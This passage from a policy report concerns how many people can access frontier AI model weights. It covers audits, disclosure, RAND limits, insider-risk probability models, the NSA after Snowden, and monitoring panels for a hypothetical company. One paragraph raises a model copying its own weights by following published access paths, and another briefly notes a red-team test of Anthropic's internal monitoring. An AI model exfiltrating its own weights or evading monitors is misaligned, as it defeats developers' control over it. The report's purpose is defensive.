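The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and could go further. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The audits' value for weight security will depend on those standards. An auditor will learn much more if required to identify everyone who has a way to access the weights than if required only to confirm that an access policy exists.

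| Rule | Does it require a control? | Does it require a count? | Who gets the description? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, for companies that sign | No, but it requires the records behind one | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| SB 53 | Only what the company has promised | No | The public, with removals |
| RAISE Act | Only what the company has promised | No | The public, with removals |
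| White House accord | Standards due January 2027 | Not yet known | Auditors |

Anthropic's proposal for legislation, the Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), follows the American pattern. It suggests that developers publish a safety framework, a report on each new model, and a risk report at least every six months. Legislators could add a headcount of people with access to model weights to the risk report with a single sentence, provided the law also defined access.

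### How raters score the companies

Independent raters have found little public evidence of how AI companies protect their model weights. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public evidence to score 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House since 2023. One commitment was to protect unreleased weights, partly by limiting access to people whose jobs require it. The average score for weight security was 17%, compared with about 50% across all the commitments, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero for weight security.

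A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence of the measures they were looking for, but the weights may be well protected. A secretive company with strong security would score worse than an open one with weaker security, so the scores are better evidence about disclosure than about the risk of theft. They are still useful because companies have little reason to keep commitments that nobody can check.

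In 2025, SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria and gave them scores from 8% to 35%. The criteria come from risk management in older industries and include whether a company has set measurable indicators of risk and of how well its controls work. A company that adopted the best practice from every other framework would have scored only 52%, so the low scores partly reflect gaps shared by all 12 frameworks.

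Both ratings depend on judgement. Two raters can disagree about whether "a small number of experts" deserves half a mark, but they would be less likely to disagree if Meta had written "no more than 20". Raters could also compare published counts from year to year, as long as the company kept its definition the same.

### Would a published count help thieves?

The case for keeping these headcounts secret is that thieves could use them to choose which company to attack. Suppose Larkfield has 2,000 employees, 65 of whom have accounts that can access the model weights. A thief who broke into employees' accounts at random would need about 30 attempts on average to reach one of the 65. At a rival of the same size with 200 such accounts, the average would be about ten, so a thief who saw both figures would start with the rival.

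Real thieves pick their targets, though, rather than choosing accounts at random. They can search professional networking sites for people who work on training or inference, and a list of likely names helps them far more than the number of people with access. They also care about which company has the best model. Anthropic already discloses which kinds of attacker its protections aren't meant to stop, and that is probably more useful to a hostile state than a headcount.

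Detailed figures are more dangerous than totals. Four people at Larkfield can make official copies of the weights. If the company published that number with their job titles, an outsider could probably work out their names. It would be safer to publish one figure for the 12 people who hold the reader role. A monthly figure could also reveal that access had jumped during a difficult training run, when staff were busy and approvals might be hasty. Larkfield could instead publish twice a year, after a three-month delay.

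Anything a company publishes may end up in AI models' training data, which complicates the decision about what to disclose. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic withheld specific weaknesses in its internal monitoring partly for this reason. Companies should also withhold descriptions of access paths, because a model trying to copy its own weights could follow them. They can publish a number such as 65 without giving a model instructions of this kind.

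Companies that still don't want to publish an exact figure have several alternatives.

Companies can confidentially report how many people have access to a regulator, who could compare companies and ask why one had five times as many as another. The regulator would need only totals and definitions, not names, so a leak from its files would do limited harm. The public wouldn't see the reports, but the regulator could publish the industry median. This works only if every company counts the same way, because a median that mixed some companies' listed access with others' effective access would be meaningless.

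A range gives the public more information. Larkfield could announce that between 51 and 100 people have effective access. But the number could then rise from 65 to 95, an increase of 46%, without leaving the range. At another company, a rise from 50 to 51 would look like a serious change because it crosses into the next range. Larkfield should also publish whether the figure rose or fell, and by roughly how much.

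An index shows how the number of people with access changes, but not the number itself. Larkfield could set its current count of 65 people to 100, then report 80 if the count fell to 52. Anyone who later learned one of the true figures could calculate the others, so an index delays disclosure more than it prevents it. Readers also couldn't tell whether the starting number was good, because a company that went from 2,000 people to 1,600 would report the same 80.

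An outside auditor can make any of these figures more credible by checking the definition, rerunning the search for access paths, looking for people the company missed, and signing a public statement that the range is correct. One case suggests that companies can allow this sort of inspection. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. According to thezvi, none was as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. The public learned that the test had taken place and roughly how it went, but not how to evade the monitors.

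Audits also have weaknesses, because the company usually pays the auditors, can limit what they see, and may choose a firm that asks easy questions. A regulator could reduce these problems by approving auditors and setting minimum tests. The auditor's statement should list any systems the auditor couldn't inspect. At Larkfield, that list would include Cloud B, which won't disclose how many of its staff can reach the weights.

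Publishing a range twice a year seems to carry little risk compared with the benefit. Larkfield should give the exact numbers to its board, its auditor and any regulator that asks, and keep the names and access paths within the security team and the auditor's staff. The public should get the range, the direction of change, the definition and the auditor's signature. A company that refuses to publish these should have to explain to the auditor what a thief would learn from them.

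## How few is few enough?

At Larkfield, 40 people are on the access list and 65 have a path to the weights. The board will want to know whether those numbers are too high. Nobody has established a safe number, but RAND has proposed limits, and we can use simple probability to estimate how much risk each extra person might add.

### RAND's limits

At its third security level, which should stop criminal groups and disloyal employees, RAND sets a maximum for three grades of access.

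| Grade of access | RAND's maximum | Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Run any code, with limited output | 100 | 10 |
| Read the weights directly, on an isolated network | 50 | 0 |
| Make copies | 20 | 4 |

Larkfield is far below all three limits but still doesn't meet the level. Its eight direct readers don't work on an isolated network, so under RAND's rules they shouldn't be reading the files. RAND also says nobody should have persistent access, which all 12 of Larkfield's weight readers have.

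The limit of 20 matters most, because in RAND's scheme only people who can make copies could leave with the whole model. Larkfield would report four such people if it checked only its authorised copiers, but 40 could do it alone once the unlisted paths are included, which is twice the limit.

RAND gives no calculation for these maximums and describes its levels as a way to calibrate security, not as a compliance standard. The limit of 100 is also hard to reconcile with RAND's output quotas, because 100 people using their full quotas could together remove a useful portion of a one-terabyte model in a month.

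The experts RAND interviewed disagreed more about the number of authorised people than about most things. Some strongly asserted that weights can't be secure unless a company cuts this number aggressively, for example to the "low tens". Others said such a cut wasn't necessary, feasible or justified. RAND's limits are a compromise. They would allow up to 170 people if the three groups didn't overlap, but only 20 with the most dangerous kind of access.

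Actual numbers were probably higher in 2024. In an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the lead author of RAND's report said that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the companies he thought took security most seriously, which he considered far too many.

Later proposals focus more on how companies vet and supervise people with access. The overview of the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues gives no maximum headcount. It sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each higher level. Only people at the top level could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and even they would have to work in pairs. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without a government's help.

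*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's levels to the research ideas behind a model and recommends dividing up information so that fewer people know all of it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to asking for the figures that Larkfield has collected. It proposes that developers report "access controls and counts by tier" to regulators in a confidential annex, but it doesn't say what count would be too high.

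### What each extra person adds

Suppose each person with access has the same chance, p, of being compromised in a given year, whether they decide to steal the weights, give in to a threat or lose a credential to a thief. If these chances are independent, the chance that all N people get through the year safely is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one doesn't is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a theft needs two compromised people, we also have to subtract the chance that there is exactly one:

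1 − (1 − p)^N − Np(1 − p)^(N − 1)

The table uses a p of 0.5%, which is only an illustration.

| People with access | Chance in a year if one is enough | Chance in a year if a theft needs two |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 0.4% |
| 40 | 18.2% | 1.7% |
| 65 | 27.8% | 4.2% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 9.0% |

Nevo made a similar calculation in his interview. He doubted that any chief executive has 50 employees they trust with at least 98% confidence not to steal the weights. Even with 50 such people, a 2% risk from each would make the chance of a leak almost two-thirds. He didn't specify a period, but a risk of 0.5% a year per person would add up to about 2% over four years, so his assumption is close to the one in the table.

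By this model, Larkfield should start by removing its 28 surplus holders. That would leave 12 people on the list and reduce the chance from 18.2% to 5.8%, without taking access from anyone who needs it.

Requiring two people to act together would help even more. The chance is 2.0% for a list of four people who can act alone, and slightly lower for a list of 40 who can act only in pairs. But the rule has to cover every path to the weights. If Larkfield required a second approval only for code changes, 55 of its 65 people could still act alone, and the chance would fall only from 27.8% to about 24%.

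The model's main weakness is that nobody knows p. If it were 0.1%, the chance for 40 people would be 3.9%. If it were 2%, the chance would be 55%. Larkfield therefore can't use the formula to decide whether 40 people is acceptable, but the formula is more useful for comparing remedies. When p is small, halving it reduces the risk about as much as halving the list. RAND recommends extensive screening every six months for people with access to the weights. If screening halved p, a list of 40 would be about as safe as an unscreened list of 20.

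### Where the model fails

People at one company use the same laptops and login system, so a single flaw can expose many of them at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a flaw that exposes everyone. If any of 40 people can act alone, the total chance of theft rises only slightly, from 18.2% to 19.0%. If a theft needs two of the 40, the chance rises from 1.7% to 2.7%, and if it needs two of only 20, it more than triples, from 0.4% to 1.4%. Cutting the list further can't bring the chance below 1%, so at that point Larkfield should work on the shared flaw instead.

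**Unequal risks.** Suppose four of the 40 people read the weights from poorly protected laptops and each have a 4.1% chance of being compromised, while the other 36 each have a 0.1% chance. The average is still 0.5%, and the total risk is almost the same as before, at 18.4%. If Larkfield halved the list by removing 20 of the safer people, the total would fall only to 16.8%. Removing the four people with poor laptops, or replacing the laptops, would lower it to about 4%.

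The formula treats compromise as random, but spies choose whom to approach. *AI Security Priorities* warns that states are recruiting insiders at American AI companies and using stolen identities and AI-generated images to get people hired remotely. A planted employee is compromised from the first day, and a state that has planted one may have planted others.

The number of targets may also matter less than how they respond. Imagine that a spy approaches Larkfield's staff one at a time. Each person has a 5% chance of agreeing to help and a 20% chance of reporting the approach, which ends the attempt. Otherwise, the spy moves on to the next person. With 40 people to try, the spy succeeds 5 ÷ (5 + 20), or 20%, of the time. Cutting the list to 12 lowers the success rate only to 19.4%, because someone usually agrees or reports the spy before the list runs out. Raising the chance of a report to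 35% lowers the success rate to 12.5%.

RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Training staff to report such behaviour may therefore do more against a patient spy than removing access from another ten people.

An outsider might steal the weights without an insider's help, by exploiting a software flaw or finding a forgotten copy. If such routes add an independent 10% chance of theft each year, and we assume that every compromised insider succeeds, the total annual chance of theft with 40 people on the list is 26.4%. Halving the list reduces it to 18.6%, a fall of less than a third, and even an empty list would leave 10%. RAND likewise says that extra spending on defending against one category of attack doesn't make up for gaps in another.

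Delaney and colleagues divide insider risk into means, motive and opportunity, and place access counts under opportunity. A shorter access list gives fewer people the opportunity to steal the weights. It doesn't change their motives, which vetting and fair treatment might affect, or limit what a thief could do once inside.

### What happened at the NSA

The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to reduce its number of privileged users after Edward Snowden's leak. Snowden, a contractor, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from its systems between August 2012 and May 2013. In August 2013, the agency's director, Keith Alexander, said it was cutting its system administrators by about 90%. ITPro's *NSA to axe 90 per cent of system administrators* reported that automation would reduce their number from 1,000 to 100.

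Some experts doubted that cutting 90% of the NSA's system administrators was the answer, according to Dark Reading's *NSA Cuts 90% Of System Admin Jobs* (2013). Schneier asked whether any administrator believed that a machine could do 90% of the job in *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins* (2013). He argued that computer systems need trusted people to run them, and that an agency with so much computing power would need thousands.

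Three years later, Congress had auditors check what the NSA had done. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven of the 40 security measures the agency began after the leak. The NSA had carried out two effectively and two partly. It had failed on the other three, including the one to reduce the number of privileged users.

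The NSA hadn't known how many privileged users it had. Shortly after the leak, it gave the Office of the Director of National Intelligence a figure from a manually updated spreadsheet, which it no longer had when the auditors asked for it. Between July and September 2013, it removed privileged access from a group of users and required them to reapply with a reason. This was a sensible way to find out who needed access, but the Department of Defense Inspector General found that the NSA reported the resulting number as a reduction when it should have used it as the starting point for one. The number of privileged users then rose steadily.

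The same thing happened with "data transfer agents", the people allowed to move data on removable devices such as USB sticks. The NSA's list of them had become corrupted before the leak, so officials estimated the total. In January 2014, the agency made all the agents reapply. It received fewer requests than it had estimated there were agents, called the difference a reduction and declared the work complete. The number of approved agents increased over the next 12 months.

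The NSA's technology director replied that the agency had acted quickly because the danger was urgent. That is a fair reason for starting without a plan, but a weaker one for reporting a reduction that nobody could verify. In *Post-Snowden Efforts to Secure N.S.A. Data Fell Short, Report Says*, Savage (2017) quotes the agency describing its overall progress as a "good news" story. The House Intelligence Committee's *Snowden report highlights* lists four of the security measures as still unfinished in August 2016.

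The public version of the audit omits all the headcounts. It credits the NSA with counting its system administrators and removing privileges from people who didn't need them, but it doesn't confirm that the number of administrators fell by 90%. System administrators are only some of the agency's privileged users, so the total could have risen even if the number of administrators fell.

That same August, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers said it had obtained the NSA's hacking tools, and prosecutors charged a contractor, Harold Martin, with taking home 50 terabytes of data from the NSA and other agencies. Savage doesn't say when either theft took place or whether having fewer privileged users would have prevented it, so the failure to cut access may not be to blame.

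The NSA case therefore can't show whether fewer privileged users mean fewer breaches, because there is no good evidence that the number fell. AI companies can't supply the evidence either, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of weights to compare with their numbers of privileged users. The argument for a short list is that fewer people with access means fewer opportunities for a breach, which is sound as far as it goes but isn't based on a measured effect. The NSA case is much better evidence that an organisation can't show it has improved if it doesn't know how many privileged users it started with.

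### A panel for Larkfield

Larkfield can still decide in advance which numbers would concern it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains how other high-risk industries do this. A company sets a threshold for each key risk indicator and a standard its controls must meet if the indicator reaches that threshold. If the controls can't meet the standard, the company pauses the risky activity. All 12 AI companies assessed in the paper scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Many relied on unmeasurable terms such as "severe" or "acceptable".

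A panel of five measures would be enough for Larkfield's board.

| Measure | Now | Data source | How often | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People on the access list | 40 | Permission system | Weekly | Head of identity systems |
| People with effective access | 65 | Search of the access graph | Weekly, and after any new provider | Head of security engineering |
| Ratio of effective to listed | 1.6 | The two figures above, from the same day | Monthly | Internal audit |
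| Surplus holders | 28 | Access logs and managers' statements of need | Monthly | Head of research |
| Person-hours of access | 28,800 | Log of permissions and their start and end times | Monthly | Head of identity systems |

The head of research owns the surplus figure because research managers know who has just finished a project, which access logs can miss.

The levels below are illustrative. At the warning level, the owner has a week to explain the figure to the chief information security officer. The alarm level triggers an action that the owner can't waive.

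| Measure | Warning | Alarm | Action at alarm | Status now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People on the access list | Over 30 | Over 50 | Nobody joins the list until someone leaves it | Warning |
| People with effective access | Over 50 | Over 70 | Security closes the largest unlisted path, or adds a second approval to it, within two weeks | Warning |
| Ratio of effective to listed | Over 1.3 | Over 2.0 | Outside testers check the unlisted paths | Warning |
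| Surplus holders | Over 5 | Over 15 | Managers justify each permission within ten days, or the system switches it off | Alarm |
| Person-hours of access | Over 5,000 | Over 20,000 | The board receives a dated plan to replace standing access | Alarm |

The strictest levels are for surplus holders, because removing them does not hinder research. The alarm for the access list is looser, because the list's length varies by chance. If Larkfield grants access to an average of four people a month, at random times, and each keeps it for ten months, the list will average 40 people but exceed 50 about 5% of the time. An alarm at 45 would go off far more often, and people would soon ignore it.

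The ratio can get worse while security improves. If Larkfield removed its 28 surplus holders, and none of them had another path, 12 people would be on the list and 37 would have effective access. The ratio would rise from 1.6 to 3.1 and set off the alarm. The alarm would still be useful, because most people with effective access would now be unlisted, but a board that saw only the ratio would think the clean-up had failed. Larkfield should always show the ratio beside the number of unlisted people, which would still be 25.

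Larkfield can also pair the alarms with standards for its controls, as Stelling and colleagues describe. For example, if more than 70 people have effective access, approvers must have refused at least 90% of planted bad requests over the past six months. If they haven't, the company makes no new copies of the weights until they meet that standard. The rule gives the chief information security officer a reason to fix the approvals before the count rises.

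### How the numbers can mislead

Once managers are accountable for a number, they have a reason to improve it even if the risk stays the same. Sometimes they will do this by accident, as the NSA may have done when it reported its new baseline as a cut. Larkfield needs a check against each likely way of doing this.

| What someone does | What happens to the panel | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Several people share one account | The access list gets shorter | Compare each account's logins with security keys, devices and building-entry records |
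| A manager renames the "weight reader" role | Its members drop off the list | Search for every identity that can open a harmless test file, whatever its role is called |
| Staff lose access before the count and get it back afterwards | The list is short on reporting day | Count on random days, and report everyone who had access at any time in the month |
| The company moves people from standing to eligible access | Standing access falls to zero | Report eligible holders on the same line |
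| An engineer leaves a system out of the access graph | Effective access falls | Compare the graph with the inventory of machines, and have testers look for missing paths |
| A manager says that everyone still needs access | The surplus disappears | Ask another manager to review a random sample |
| Someone starts from an inflated estimate | Any real count looks like a reduction | Save the full list of names behind the starting figure, and have an auditor sign it |

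Shared accounts do the most harm, because they weaken security as well as making the count less accurate. If five readers used one login, the list would shrink from 40 entries to 36. The log would no longer show which of them opened a file, and a stolen credential would be harder to trace. RAND prohibits shared accounts even at its lowest security level.

Renamed roles are harder to catch because companies have good reasons to reorganise their permissions. Suppose Larkfield splits the reader role into "model evaluation" and "storage support", and the report counts only people whose role has "weight" in its name. The report would then miss all 12 readers, even if nobody meant to hide them. Testing what each identity can open avoids this problem, as long as the test file has the same protection as the weights.

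Someone besides the people responsible for the numbers should check them. Once a quarter, internal audit could recalculate one measure, chosen at random, from the original records. If its result differed from theirs by more than two people, the board would see both figures and the reason for the difference. Larkfield should also avoid tying bonuses to the size of the list. A bonus for finding unlisted paths would raise the count at first, but the company would learn where its weights were exposed.

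### What a shorter list costs research

The experts who opposed deep cuts had a serious argument. Nevo accepted that AI companies in some sense need hundreds of people to work with the weights, including those who develop models, build infrastructure and study how models work. He called the choice between security and research "a very painful tradeoff". When RAND suggested letting staff use only code the security team had approved, some of the employees it interviewed complained.

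Nevo's answer, like RAND's, was to use interfaces that make copying hard. Much of the inconvenience comes from tools that send more data than anyone needs. A researcher who plots a graph on a protected server might receive a one-megabyte image, which would take about 22 hours at 100 bits per second. If the server instead sent the 200 numbers behind the graph, at 32 bits each, they would arrive in about a minute, and the researcher's own computer could draw the graph. Rewriting the tools to work this way is a one-time task.

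Some work may not be possible through such an interface. Nevo said people disagree about whether certain research into models' internal workings requires reading large parts of the weights. Researchers who need that access could still use an isolated room.

Restricting access to weights is also easier than restricting access to ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights can be stored on a central server, while research insights spread through code, documents and conversation. Protecting insights at the highest levels could mean limiting where researchers travel and whom they talk to. A company can limit access to its weights to a few people without imposing those restrictions on its staff.

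Suppose Larkfield moved six of its 12 weight readers to the limited-output server. At a p of 0.5%, the yearly chance that at least one reader is compromised would fall from 5.8% to 3.0%. Nevo valued the weights at hundreds of millions of dollars or more. If a theft would cost Larkfield $500 million, the move would save about $14 million a year on average. If the six researchers each lost a tenth of their time, and a researcher's time were worth $1 million a year, the move would cost $600,000 a year. It would pay for itself even if p were only about 0.02%. This rough estimate leaves out harm to the public, which would strengthen the case for the move, and the chance that a frustrated researcher resigns, which would weaken it.

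There is also a lower limit. Suppose Larkfield wants two people on duty at all hours who can restore the weights together after a failure. A week has 21 eight-hour shifts, and with two people on each, that makes 42 places to fill. If each person works five shifts, Larkfield needs at least nine people, before allowing for holidays and illness. With fewer people, it would sometimes have to wait for someone to wake up or let one person act alone, which would remove the best protection in the model. A reasonable target for the number of people with the power to copy or restore the whole model is between nine and RAND's limit of 20, with two of them needed each time. Larkfield's four official copiers are too few to provide this cover, and the 40 people who can take the whole model alone are twice RAND's limit.
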